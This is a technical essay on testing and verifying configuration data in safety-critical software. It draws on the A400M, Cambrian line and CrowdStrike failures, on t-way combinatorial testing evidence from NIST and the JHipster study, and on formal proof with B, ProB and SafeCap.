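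The nuclear criterion is also unclear about how to treat settings. Its list of tests covers inputs, logic paths and modes but doesn't mention adjustable parameters, yet the tested system must accurately represent the installed one. If a plant later changes the pressure at which the reactor shuts down, the tested system no longer exactly matches the installed one. The applicant could have treated that setting as one more input, but a 12-bit setting would have multiplied the number of tests by 4,096. Otherwise, the plant would need to repeat the tests with the new value or explain from the design why the old results still apply. Muhlheim and Wood list changes to such settings among the ways maintenance introduces hidden faults, which they call a dominant cause of failures in application software.

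## What has gone wrong with configuration data in service?

Wrong or missing configuration data can disable a program that has passed its tests. This happened to the engine controls of an Airbus A400M military transport in 2015, to the signalling on a railway line in Wales in 2017, and to millions of Windows computers in 2024. In each case, one item was missing, damaged or unusable, and nobody found out in time. As far as is known, none of these failures required a rare combination of valid settings.

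### The A400M's missing engine data

In May 2015, four of the six crew members died when an A400M on a test flight crashed near Seville. Spanish military investigators completed a confidential report on the crash in 2017. Hepher (2017) describes its findings in the Reuters article *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash*, based on extracts from the report and accounts from three people familiar with the inquiry.

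Each of the aircraft's four engines has an electronic control unit. According to AirLive's *Airbus transport #A400M crash caused by “wipe” of critical engine control data* (2015), a blog post that relays a Reuters story, three of the four units had lost a file of torque calibration parameters. An engine control unit uses such parameters to calculate the engine's torque, or twisting force, from a sensor reading.

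Airbus workers had installed software on the aircraft before the flight. Hepher reports that the first attempt failed and wiped the data for three engines, and that the later upload did not restore the data. The file may well have been correct before the failed attempt. If so, checking its contents beforehand would not have prevented the accident.

The pilots had no warning until the engines failed. According to Hepher's sources, the three engines stuck at maximum power after take-off. When air traffic controllers told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, the crew reduced thrust and the engines locked at idle. The aircraft came down in a field seconds later with one engine working. Airbus' *Statement regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M operators* also reports that engines 1, 2 and 3 did not respond to the crew. This was a common-cause failure, since one bad installation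 disabled three engines.

The engine makers had warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency of a similar problem in October 2014. They said that installation errors could lead to a loss of engine data, and that technicians might get no warning before take-off. The investigators found that the response was inadequate and that the warning should have led to a fuller risk analysis.

The warning concerned human error and the problem at Seville was technical, but a check for missing data before take-off would have worked in either case, however the data was lost. Engineers could probably have found the weakness by interrupting an installation on the ground, trying again, and checking whether the control unit had all its data and reported any gap. Testing the engine control with more torque values would not have revealed it.

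Airbus and the engine makers still disagreed about the cause two years later. The engine makers said their own staff should have installed the software, using their own equipment. Airbus said it had the authority to do the work and that the design did not meet its specifications, which the engine makers denied. The German broadcaster DW reported that, soon after the crash, Airbus's strategy chief had told a newspaper there was "a serious final assembly quality problem", while the company's defence division had told another reporter it was too early to draw conclusions.

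On 19 May 2015, Airbus told A400M operators to check every engine's control unit before the next flight. Its *Statement regarding Alert Operator Transmission (AOT) to A400M operators* also announced additional checks after later engine changes. By 2017, Airbus said it had reviewed all its systems and acted to prevent the same chain of causes from recurring, but it gave Reuters no details.

### Speed limits that disappeared from the Cambrian line

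The Cambrian lines have no lineside signals. A control centre at Machynlleth radios each train its permission to move and its maximum speed, and a screen in the cab shows them to the driver. In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions were in force near level crossings, to give people enough time to see a train coming.

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains on the Cambrian Coast line ran without temporary speed restriction data. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault. Nobody was hurt. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) took two years to work out what had probably happened. Its report, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), is unusually detailed.

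The radio block centre, the computer that sends the radio messages, held temporary restrictions in memory and lost them whenever its software restarted. It restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, as a safe response to conflicts it could not resolve. Another system, GEST, then had to send the restrictions again.

GEST's database held each restriction in two forms, one giving its position in kilometres and the other its distance from a beacon on the track. Both were supposed to have the same identity. In laboratory tests after the incident, the supplier's engineers found that if the two identities didn't match, a central part of the software stopped when the server restarted and read the database. The rest kept running, so everything looked normal. But the next time the radio block centre restarted, GEST sent it no restrictions.

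RAIB calls this explanation probable. During the repair, staff deleted the database and the system overwrote its logs, so nobody could confirm that an identity had changed or determine how.

After each restart, signallers checked for missing restrictions by comparing the GEST display with a printed list before letting trains run. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, depended on this comparison because it had built GEST only to safety level 2 of 4, while the speed information needed level 4. But the part of the software that had stopped was also the part that updated the display. The display kept showing the old restrictions, all marked with green flags, and the button for resuming service became available. Signallers could therefore follow the procedure exactly and still wrongly conclude that no restrictions were missing.

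One requirement said that the displayed restrictions must always agree with those in the radio block centre. The project's documents listed validation test 27 as the test for this requirement, but RAIB found that nothing in the test would show whether the software complied. A test would have exposed the fault if it had restarted GEST with one mismatched identity, restarted the radio block centre, and then compared the display with what a train received.

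A requirement for the display to get its data by a separate path from the upload might have given testers a reason to try that sequence, but nobody had written one. Engineers in France wrote the requirements and a team in Spain developed the software. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably didn't know that the separation mattered. RAIB accepts that testing every combination of variables is impracticable for such software, and says developers should normally analyse how the software could fail as well as test it. Ansaldo STS could not produce a record of any analysis identifying this weakness.

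Much of the safety documentation was based on a French high-speed line. Engineers there later moved temporary restrictions into permanent memory so that track maintenance staff would not have to check them after every restart. This change also happened to prevent the problem. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change to the Cambrian system, but considered the signallers' check sufficient.

After the incident, staff at Machynlleth entered the restrictions by hand following each restart and sent a test train to verify them. They later replaced this with a second, deliberate restart and a check against a separate data logger, and began checking the transmitted restrictions every day. RAIB still recommended a technical solution that did not depend on people following a procedure. A letter from the rail regulator listed that recommendation as "Closed" more than six years after the incident (Stewart,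 2024). An earlier letter reported that the supplier had finished reviewing its safety processes (ORR, 2020).

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that was not safety-certified, but it is a useful comparison because the company published a detailed account of how a data file crashed a program that had passed its tests.

CrowdStrike's sensor looks for attacks by comparing activity on a computer with rules in data files, which the company can update without changing the program. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of rule introduced in February 2024 had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

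This made no difference for several months because all the rules in the automated tests, and the first rules that customers received, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never tried to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the earlier updates "performed as expected in production".

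On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific match in the twenty-first field. The program tried to read a value beyond the end of its list. Because the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were affected.

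Another program, the Content Validator, had checked the file before release by comparing it with a definition that listed 21 fields. The file matched the definition, but neither matched the program that used the file.

A very small test would have found the fault. The testers chose 12 cases to represent normal use, and all 12 had a wildcard in the last field. If they had used a coin toss to choose between a wildcard and a specific match in each case, the chance of getting 12 wildcards would have been 1 in 4,096. Loading the new file on a single test computer before release would very probably have crashed that computer. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the first rule of the new type but did not require the same test for later rules.

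The sensor had also passed Microsoft's certification tests for Windows drivers, with the latest data files available at the time. Those tests could not show that every later file would be correct. The same limit applies when an authority certifies an engine control using sample sensor maps.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. Its build tools now compare the number of fields with the number of values. Automated tests try a specific match in every field, and the company tests every new rule. CrowdStrike also began releasing updates to small groups of computers first and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

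### One bad item or a rare combination?

Testing every permitted configuration would not have prevented the A400M crash, because a control unit with missing data isn't in a permitted configuration. On the Cambrian line, testers could have tried all 128 on/off combinations of the seven restrictions and seen GEST reload them correctly each time, as long as the database was intact. At CrowdStrike, testing every combination would have exposed the fault, but so would a single test with a suitable value in the last field.

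For the Cambrian failure to occur, an identity had to change, then the GEST server had to restart and read it, and then the radio block centre had to restart. Only the changed identity was a wrong value, and restarts of the radio block centre were routine. The hard part for a tester was thinking to try damaged data followed by a restart, and testing more combinations of valid restrictions would not have helped with that.

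These cases suggest that some testing should cover data that are missing, damaged or inconsistent with the program. Developers following DO-178C are already expected to show that the code copes safely with files that don't fit the declared structure. For a file with 100 elements, removing each element in turn and then corrupting each in turn takes only 200 tests, though these won't cover every kind of damage. Testers also need to interrupt the installation and restart the equipment, since a file that was correct when approved can still go wrong later.

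The checks need testing too, because a check that has only ever received good data could be approving everything. On the Cambrian line, one software failure both lost the restrictions and left the display showing them. At CrowdStrike, the validator and the people writing rules relied on the same incorrect definition, so both made the same mistake. Engineers can test for such failures by deliberately making the data wrong and seeing whether the check detects the error.

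Rare combinations of settings may still matter, because published investigations may include too few of the failures they cause. Investigators can usually recognise a missing file, but a failure that needs four particular settings may disappear when someone restarts the equipment and never be fully explained.

Three cases would be too few to estimate the proportion even without this bias. Suppose someone had drawn them at random from all failures involving configuration data, and none had come from a rare combination. The 95% upper limit on the share of such failures would be

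$$1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63,$$

so rare combinations could still account for well over half. In fact, these cases were not a random sample, since they attracted attention because of deaths, a serious signalling failure and a worldwide outage. They also provide no count of the configuration files that people loaded without any trouble, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a file causes a failure.

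## How many combinations must be run to find the faults?

Ten on-off settings allow 1,024 configurations, and a rig that tests one per minute could run them all in 17 hours. Thirty settings with four values each allow 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, configurations. At one test per millisecond, running them all would take about 36 million years.

Most faults depend on only a few settings, and a single test tries many small groups of settings at once. In t-way testing, testers use both facts by choosing a number t and making sure that every combination of values of any t settings appears in at least one test. The 2-way version is called pairwise testing. If no fault needs more than t particular values to trigger it, these tests will trigger every fault. Nobody can know in advance whether a program meets that condition, so the case for the method depends on how many settings it took to trigger past failures.

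### Every triple of ten switches in 13 tests

Three switches have eight configurations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of off and on. A set of tests with this property is called a covering array.

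Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, work through a larger example with ten switches and groups of three. There are

$$\binom{10}{3} = \frac{10 \times 9 \times 8}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 120$$

ways to choose three switches out of ten. Each triple has 2³ = 8 possible settings, so there are 120 × 8 = 960 combinations to cover. One test sets all ten switches and therefore covers one combination for each of the 120 triples. With no overlap at all, eight tests would do the job. Some overlap is unavoidable, and the best array they show has 13 tests. Those tests contain 1,560 combinations, of which 600 are repeats.

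Finding the smallest possible array is hard, but programs can find reasonably small ones. They often use a greedy method, repeatedly adding a test that covers as many of the remaining combinations as possible.

The 13 tests are certain to trigger any fault that needs up to three particular switch positions. They might or might not trigger a fault that needs four, because any four switches have 16 possible settings and 13 tests can include at most 13 of them.

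### How the number of tests grows

For $n$ settings with $v$ values each, the number of tests is roughly proportional to

$$v^t \log n.$$

Adding settings is therefore cheap. Going from 10 switches to 34 raises the number of configurations from about a thousand to 17 billion, but 33 tests still cover every triple and 85 cover every group of four. Raising $t$ is expensive, as an example from the same slides shows. Nine settings on an Android phone, with three to five values each, allow 172,800 configurations:

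| t | Fewest tests that could possibly work | Tests generated | Share of all configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 29 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 100 | 137 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 400 | 625 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 2,532 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 9,168 | 5.3% |

The second column is the product of the value counts of the t settings with the most values. For example, two of the phone's settings have five values each, so covering every combination of that pair takes at least 25 tests.

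For the thirty settings with four values each, testing every combination of values within every group of six settings takes at least 4⁶ = 4,096 tests, and probably several times that. At a millisecond per test, they would finish within minutes, while testing every combination of all thirty settings would take 36 million years.

### How many factors real failures involve

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has promoted t-way testing since the early 2000s, mainly because of its own studies of failure reports. Its researchers counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure to occur. For example, the count was two for a recalled ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was zero and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute.

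*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examines 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and compares them with earlier results for medical devices. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) covers the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The NASA percentages below are as quoted in *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study for Software* (Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019).

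| Software | Reports | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Most factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 | 65% | 97% | 97–99% | 4 |
| NASA data system | 329 | 67% | 93% | 98% | 6 or fewer |
| Web browser | 194 | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Web server | 171 | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |

Pairwise testing would have missed about a quarter of the browser bugs and 30% of the server bugs. In an earlier NASA experiment with planning software for the Deep Space 1 probe, pairwise tests found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces.

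The figure of six is based on few reports. Given the percentages, only one browser bug and at most six server bugs needed six conditions. NIST has since studied other software, including databases and network programs. In *Our Research Program*, Kuhn puts the maximum at six variables "in thousands of failure reports".

A plausible reason for the pattern is that few programmers write conditions with as many as seven variables. The condition "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300" creates a branch that depends on two variables, and a mistake inside that branch appears only when both parts of the condition are true. The NIST researchers counted the variables in 7,685 conditions from avionics software and found a distribution similar to that of faults in untested programs. But conditions accumulate when branches are nested, so a mistake several levels down can depend on many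 more variables than any single line mentions.

### Running all 26,256 configurations

Failure reports include only the faults people noticed. Finding out what a sample of configurations misses requires running all of them. In *Test them all, is it worth it?*, Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) ran every configuration of JHipster, a program that generates the code for a web application from the user's choice of database, login method, build tools and other options.

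JHipster had 48 options and 15 rules for combining them, which allowed 162,508 configurations. The researchers reduced this number, mainly by leaving out a proprietary database and applications with only a server or only a client. They also made the test frameworks compulsory and added a choice about how to deploy the application. These changes left 26,256 configurations. Two people took four months to build the test setup. The tests then ran on 80 machines for four nights and used 4,376 hours of computing time, an average of ten minutes per configuration.

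Of the 26,256 configurations, 9,376 failed to compile or build, or almost 36%. Six faults accounted for 9,134 of these failures, and the researchers blamed the other 242 on their own network and tools. Five of the faults each needed two particular options and the sixth needed four. With the full results in hand, Halin and colleagues could check how many of the six faults various smaller samples would have found:

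| How the sample was chosen | Configurations | Faults found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| JHipster developers' own choice | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 12 | 2.7 on average |
| As different from each other as possible | 12 | 2.8 on average |
| 2-way | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 on average |
| 3-way | 126 | 6 |
| Random | 126 | 5.3 on average |
| 4-way | 374 | 6 |
| Random | 374 | 5.6 on average |

With 36% of configurations failing, 12 chosen at random would all pass only about once in 200 tries, so the developers' result wasn't bad luck. The developers had picked the most popular options, which presumably worked because so many people used them. They told the researchers that missing a problem in a popular option would force an emergency release, while missing one in a rare option would not. That policy is sensible for a free web tool, but a certifier also has to consider the one customer with the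 unusual configuration.

The 3-way sample found the fault that needed four options, although it was designed to cover only combinations of three. But that fault affected 1,468 configurations, or 5.6% of them, so a random sample of 126 would include at least one more than 99.9% of the time. A fault that needed only two options, a particular database and login through a social network, affected just 128 configurations. A random sample of 126 has only about a 46% chance of including one of those, while pairwise testing is certain to. The chance of finding a fault at random therefore depends on the share of configurations it affects, which the number of options involved does not determine. The best argument for t-way over random sampling is that a t-way sample is sure to include even a very rare combination of t or fewer options.

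Testing all configurations did not test all of the software's behaviour, because on average the tests ran only about 45% of the lines of Java code and 32% of the JavaScript. When a configuration fails to build, testers also can't find out whether the rest of it works. One fault can hide another in this way in a t-way sample too. If a third of the tests stop early, the combinations in them have been included in a test, but testers have learned little about them and need to run them again after each repair.

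A second comparison with an exhaustive set shows how hard it is to choose t. NIST had written 36,626 tests for the way browsers handle events such as mouse clicks, covering every combination of a chosen set of values. Kuhn and colleagues report that the 2-way tests produced 27 failures. The 3-way tests, almost twice as many, also produced 27. The 4-way tests then produced 72, and neither the 5-way nor the 6-way tests produced any more. These 72 were all the failures in the exhaustive set, and the 4-way tests had reached them with 5% of its size. But a tester who stopped at triples, because they had added nothing to pairs, would have missed 45 of them. (These are failed tests rather than faults, and one fault may have caused many of them.)

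Graduate students compared t-way tests of a subway control system with the company's existing tests. The company's 438 tests had found 7 bugs. The students' 296 tests found 22 but missed one of the company's 7.

### A pressure sensor for nuclear plants

Elks and colleagues at Virginia Commonwealth University studied whether t-way testing could replace the "100% tested" standard that US nuclear regulators had set for simple devices. They did the work for Idaho National Laboratory with NIST researchers who had developed the method. They tested a digital pressure sensor whose software had been used for years in a drone's autopilot.

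The team ran tests on the sensor itself, at roughly two per second, and focused on two functions. The first, which converts raw readings into a pressure, passed all 3,663 tests, which covered up to 6-way combinations. The second is a Kalman filter, which reduces noise by mixing each new reading with the previous estimate. It has five inputs, and the team chose six values for each, including zero, a typical value and the largest number the format can hold.

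| t | Tests | Failed | Distinct defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 316 | 40 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,608 | 219 | 2 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 1,921 | 2 |

Since 6⁵ = 7,776, the last row covers every combination of the chosen values. Running them all took an hour and revealed no faults beyond those the first 48 tests had found in under a minute. The filter also stores numbers from one reading to the next, which would normally require testing sequences of readings. The team avoided this by setting the stored numbers directly, as if they were inputs.

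This is encouraging, but pairwise testing was a little lucky here. One of the two defects was a missing check for division by zero. The filter calculates the weight of a new reading as

$$K = \frac{P + V_P}{P + V_P + V_M},$$

where $P$ is the uncertainty of the current estimate, and $V_P$ and $V_M$ allow for changes in pressure and for sensor noise. The bottom line is zero only if three numbers add up to zero. Pairwise testing doesn't guarantee a test like that, but one of the 48 happened to set all three to zero.

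The way the team judged the outputs is more worrying, because they calculated the expected answers from the same equations the filter uses. In all six failed pairwise tests, the program's output agreed with the expected answer, since both were either infinity or the computer's code for "not a number". The tests apparently counted as failures only because the comparison can't treat those values as equal. When both were the same ordinary number, the test passed, even if the input was a hugely negative uncertainty, which makes no physical sense.

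The report also lists a third defect, in the pressure function, which accepts readings larger than the sensor can send when it should reject them. Every test of the function passed, including those with such readings, so evidently the automatic comparison did not detect the defect and a person did. A person can look at each result of 48 tests, but with 7,776 the team has to rely on the oracle.

The study covers a small part of one device and leaves out the operating system. Elks and colleagues had prepared about 42 versions of the code with known faults planted in them, but had not yet tried the method on these, and they call their evidence preliminary. They also discuss how to measure coverage. Testing six of the roughly four billion values that a 32-bit number can take is exhaustive only if the other values behave like those six.

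### From "few factors" to "as good as exhaustive"

According to the 2004 paper, if combinations of at most n parameters trigger every fault, testing all those combinations is "effectively equivalent to exhaustive testing", provided that the variables have few values and the software doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events. The paper says nobody can know n in advance, and suggests estimating it from the history of similar software and adding one.

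NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* goes further, saying that 4-way to 6-way testing gives "very strong assurance" and is "effectively exhaustive". But it also says that this testing is not guaranteed to find every defect.

Even if the failure reports were a random sample of all faults, they would not rule out faults that need more than six factors to trigger them. The four studies in the table cover about 800 reports, and none describes a failure that needed more than six. By the same $3/n$ rule used for failure-free tests, the 95% upper limit on the share of faults that need more than six is about 0.4%. A program with 20 remaining faults could then have up to a 7% chance of containing at least one such fault. That would be a good result for most software, but it is hard to accept for software that could destroy an aircraft.

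The reports are not a random sample. Kuhn and Reilly warn that the reports don't show how much testing had been done, so people may have found the easier bugs. Of the 342 medical recalls, 233 did not contain enough information to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight particular settings is likely to end up in that group, if anyone reports it at all. If each of the eight settings has four values, the failure occurs in only one configuration in 65,536.

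There are errors in the other direction too. Server bug reports often listed a whole set of configuration settings when perhaps only one or two of them mattered, which would make the count too high. And if testing removed the simple faults first, products in use should have more complicated failures than products in development. The medical devices, which were already in use, had simpler ones than the browser and the server. (They may also have been simpler programs.)

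JHipster gives some direct evidence on this point. Halin and colleagues withheld the faults they had found to see whether the project's users and developers would find them. Most appeared in the project's public reports over the next three months. The researchers ran every configuration in their narrowed set and found no fault that needed five or more options. They conclude that bug reports are a good approximation of the real faults. But they studied only one program, and each fault they found broke at least 128 configurations. A fault that broke only one configuration could easily have been lost among the 242 failures they attributed to their equipment.

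A clean t-way run also doesn't give a failure rate, because the tests are not random draws from the operational profile. Kuhn and colleagues make this mistake in their slides on a network simulator with 14 settings and about 31 million configurations, in some of which the network locks up. A 4-way set of 752 tests found 14 such configurations, and they divide 14 by 31 million to get a rate of 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. But they had run only 752 of the 31 million configurations. Random sets of the same size found slightly fewer lockups, 10 to 13 on average, but give a much better estimate of the rate, about 1.5% of all configurations, or nearly half a million.

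### Values, rules and the order of events

Even 6-way testing can miss a fault that depends on just one factor. Daniels and Tudor's program that mishandles 29 February would pass every test in a covering array if the testers chose 1 March and 1 September to represent the calendar. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 when a number conversion failed, and the 2004 paper counts this as a one-factor failure because the only condition was a horizontal speed higher than Ariane 4's. If the testers had taken their speeds from Ariane 4 flights, their tests would have missed this failure whatever the value of t.

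For settings with a continuous range, testers divide the range into classes and assume the program treats all values in a class alike. They usually add values at and just beyond the limits, where programmers often make mistakes. Using more values is safer, but doubling the number per setting multiplies the size of a 4-way set by about 16 and a 6-way set by about 64. To choose the values well, testers need to know where the program changes its behaviour, which they learn from the requirements and the design.

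Some settings cannot be used together. If a covering array ignores the rules about this, some of its tests will be configurations that cannot run, and the permitted combinations in those tests will go untested. Modern tools can apply the rules, but someone has to write them down correctly. Halin and colleagues spent about two weeks working out JHipster's rules from its source code. If they had wrongly listed a permitted combination as impossible, neither the samples nor the "exhaustive" run would have included it.

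The order of events matters a great deal in control software. For this reason, Kuhn and Reilly thought in 2002 that t-way testing would not be effective for most real-time software, although it might suit parts of it. NIST researchers later extended t-way testing to sequences of events. Six events can happen in 720 different orders, and there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to pick three of them in a particular order. Other events may come between the three, so each test of all six events covers 20 of these sequences, one for each group of three events. Ten tests are enough to cover all 120. Covering every ordered pair takes only two tests, one with the events in any order and one with that order reversed.

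Tests covering every order of three events would have included the sequence that probably caused the 2017 failure on the Cambrian line, but only if someone had listed a damaged restriction identity as one of the events.

Sequence tests of this kind also don't specify how long to wait between events. For example, a fuel control might fail only if the pilot moves the lever within half a second of a sensor fault. A test with the events in the right order but ten seconds apart would pass. Testers could treat the delay as one more setting, with values such as a tenth of a second, one second and ten seconds, but they would need a reason to suspect that the delay matters.

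## How can design and proof cover settings that were never tested?

Covering arrays give good evidence about combinations of a few settings, but they leave almost all complete configurations untested. To rely on the untested ones, a developer has to explain why they will behave correctly. The developer can make this easier by designing the software so that most combinations make no difference, or by preventing anyone from loading them. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every value that remains.

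### Six groups of five

Thirty on-off settings allow 2³⁰ configurations, or about a billion. Suppose that they belong to six functions with five settings each, and that the developer proves that no function's settings affect another function. If $x$ stands for the inputs and $s_i$ for the five settings of function $i$, the function's output is

$$y_i = f_i(x, s_i),$$

and the other 25 settings don't appear. A requirement about this output holds in all billion configurations if it holds for the function's own 2⁵ = 32. The six functions therefore have 6 × 32 = 192 cases. A rig could even cover them in 32 runs, because each run sets all six groups at once. (Each case still needs tests with different sensor readings.)

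The developer must show that the functions cannot interfere with each other. Aircraft traditionally had separate computers for the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) explains that this separation kept a fault in one from spreading easily to the others. Functions that share a computer need partitioning instead. The hardware stops each function from writing to another's memory, and a fixed schedule stops a slow function from using another's time. The functions must also share no data, except in exchanges that the analysis accounts for.

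*A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* expresses partitioning requirements mathematically and applies them to three candidate designs. Rapita Systems points out that ARINC 653, the usual standard for sharing an avionics computer, defines what partitioning should do but not how to assure that it works. An operating system that follows the standard therefore still needs evidence that its partitioning works.

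A single overlooked link between functions can leave many combinations untested. Suppose two of the six functions use the same memory location, so their ten settings form one group with 1,024 combinations. If the developer tested each function with the other at its default settings, the tests covered only 63 of these, or 6%. A developer who knew about the link would need 1,024 cases for this group and 32 for each of the other four functions. The total of 1,152 is still manageable.

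Two functions may also be linked outside the computer. An anti-icing function that takes hot air from the compressor changes how the engine responds to fuel, even if it shares no data with the fuel control.

Settings often affect each other. In *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage*, Kumar and Simon (2024) looked for dependencies among the six parameters of a microprocessor design at the chipmaker Infineon. They found a dependency rate of 93%, which would be 14 of the 15 pairs. Most of the dependencies ran through signals that select which data to use, rather than through the data, so a search for shared data could have missed them. For an open-source processor with more on-off features, the rate was 47%.

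Running a covering array over all thirty settings is also a sensible precaution. Covering every group of four settings, whichever functions they belong to, would take at most 85 tests.

### Keeping other configurations out

Making the software refuse all but a short list of approved configurations works for optional functions, which the manufacturer chooses, but not for calibration data, which differ from unit to unit.

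When a list would be too long, the developer can write rules instead. In Kumar and Simon's example, three rules reduce a small circuit's 256 configurations to 48. One of the rules requires two parameters to be equal. Kumar and Simon cover every permitted pair of values in 16 runs, but a developer could probably run all 48 configurations.

People can still load a forbidden file by mistake, so the equipment should check every file as it loads. It can compare the file's checksum with a list of approved ones, or apply the rules directly. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a railway tool that rejects any data in which an item refers to one that doesn't exist. An engine control that rejects a file has no data to work with, so the check should run in the hangar, not in flight. Load-time checks won't catch a consistent file that belongs to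 another aircraft.

A developer who generates files with a tool can either qualify the tool, by showing that it is reliable enough for the job, or check its output. Siemens chose to check the output for its metro control software. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* (Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues) reports that Siemens engineers extracted the track data from the finished program code rather than from the description used to generate it. Their checks could therefore also catch the generator's mistakes.

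The checking tool also needs validation. Bendisposto (2014) explains in *Who watches the watchers* that ProB, the tool Siemens adopted, fell into class T2 of the railway standard EN 50128, so it required some documentation and validation.

### Testing only the extremes

Some outputs always rise or always fall as a setting increases. Suppose a train control program works out stopping distance from the speed $v$, the delay before braking $t$ and the braking rate $b$:

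$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The stopping distance rises with speed and delay, and falls with stronger braking. If the settings allow speeds up to 40 m/s, delays up to 3 seconds and braking rates down to 0.5 m/s², the longest distance is 120 + 1,600 = 1,720 metres. No other permitted combination gives a longer distance, so one test at this extreme is enough to check an upper limit.

Sometimes whether raising one setting makes the result better or worse depends on the other settings. The worst case still occurs with every setting at its minimum or maximum, but the developer may not know which combination it is. Ten settings have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such combinations, compared with 10²⁰ possible configurations if each setting has a hundred values.

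The developer has to establish the direction from the design, because tests at the extremes can't reveal a problem in the middle. For example, a pump might run smoothly at its lowest and highest speeds but shake a pipe at one speed in between. The program must also follow the formula. If $v^2$ is too large for the space reserved for it, the stored number may wrap round to a small one, which would make the calculated distance suddenly drop.

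### One proof for every value

A proof can cover every permitted value by treating the parameters as unknowns, as in algebra. For example, a limiter keeps a fuel command $x$ between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$, both taken from the parameter file:

$$y = \min(\max(x, L),\, U).$$

The output $y$ should satisfy $L \le y \le U$. Let $m = \max(x, L)$, so $m$ is at least $L$ whatever the command $x$ is. The output is the smaller of $m$ and $U$, so it can't exceed $U$. If $L \le U$, then $m$ and $U$ are both at least $L$, so the output is too. The output therefore stays in range for every command and every pair of limits with $L \le U$.

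If the command and both limits are 16-bit numbers, they have far too many combinations to test. The proof also shows that the software should check that $L \le U$ when it loads the file. Without this check, someone could enter $L = 10$ and $U = 5$, and the output would be 5 for every command, which is below the lower limit.

For larger programs, engineers use software called a solver to look for a counterexample, which here would be values with $L \le U$ that put $y$ out of range. If the solver shows that none exist, it has proved the requirement.

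### Metro lines

Siemens has used this approach on several metro lines. Its engineers write one general model of the control software in B, a mathematical language, and leave the track layout as unknown constants. They prove that the model is correct if those constants meet certain assumptions, for example that every set of points has a default position. These assumptions serve the same purpose as $L \le U$ in the limiter. For each new line, the engineers check that the real track data satisfy the assumptions.

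This checking can be a lot of work. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that in the early 2000s, people usually took more than six months to check 100,000 items of railway data against 1,000 rules, while the data kept changing.

The San Juan metro in Puerto Rico had about 300 assumptions to check. Siemens's existing tool could not check about 80 of them, and checking those by hand took one person about a month. Leuschel and colleagues then checked all the assumptions with ProB in about 17 minutes, and a later version took less than a minute. ProB found four errors. Siemens had already found the same four by hand but had not told the researchers. On line 1 of the Paris Métro, 2,024 checks revealed 12 problems, which Siemens fixed before delivery. On a line in São Paulo, ProB found errors that the existing process had missed.

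The agreement between ProB and the manual check is good evidence that ProB checked the assumptions correctly, but weaker evidence that the list of assumptions was complete, because both used the same list.

### Interlockings

On UK main lines, the data for a Solid State Interlocking are more like a program, with instructions specific to each site. A tool called SafeCap therefore proves each site's data safe separately. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the method.

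One of SafeCap's rules is that points must not move unless the track over them is clear. SafeCap proves that the rule holds when the system starts and that no update can break it. By induction, the rule then holds after any number of updates in any order. A typical interlocking has about 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible states but only around 10,000 possible updates. With about 50 rules, that makes about 500,000 statements to prove. On three recent projects, each with 55 rules, SafeCap took between 3 and 265 seconds.

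Sometimes an update would break a rule only in circumstances that other rules make impossible. Iliasov and colleagues report these cases as vulnerabilities, since a later change to apparently unrelated data could make those circumstances possible. SafeCap also fails to prove some true statements. This happens with fewer than one in 10,000, but that could still mean up to 50 false alarms in a typical project.

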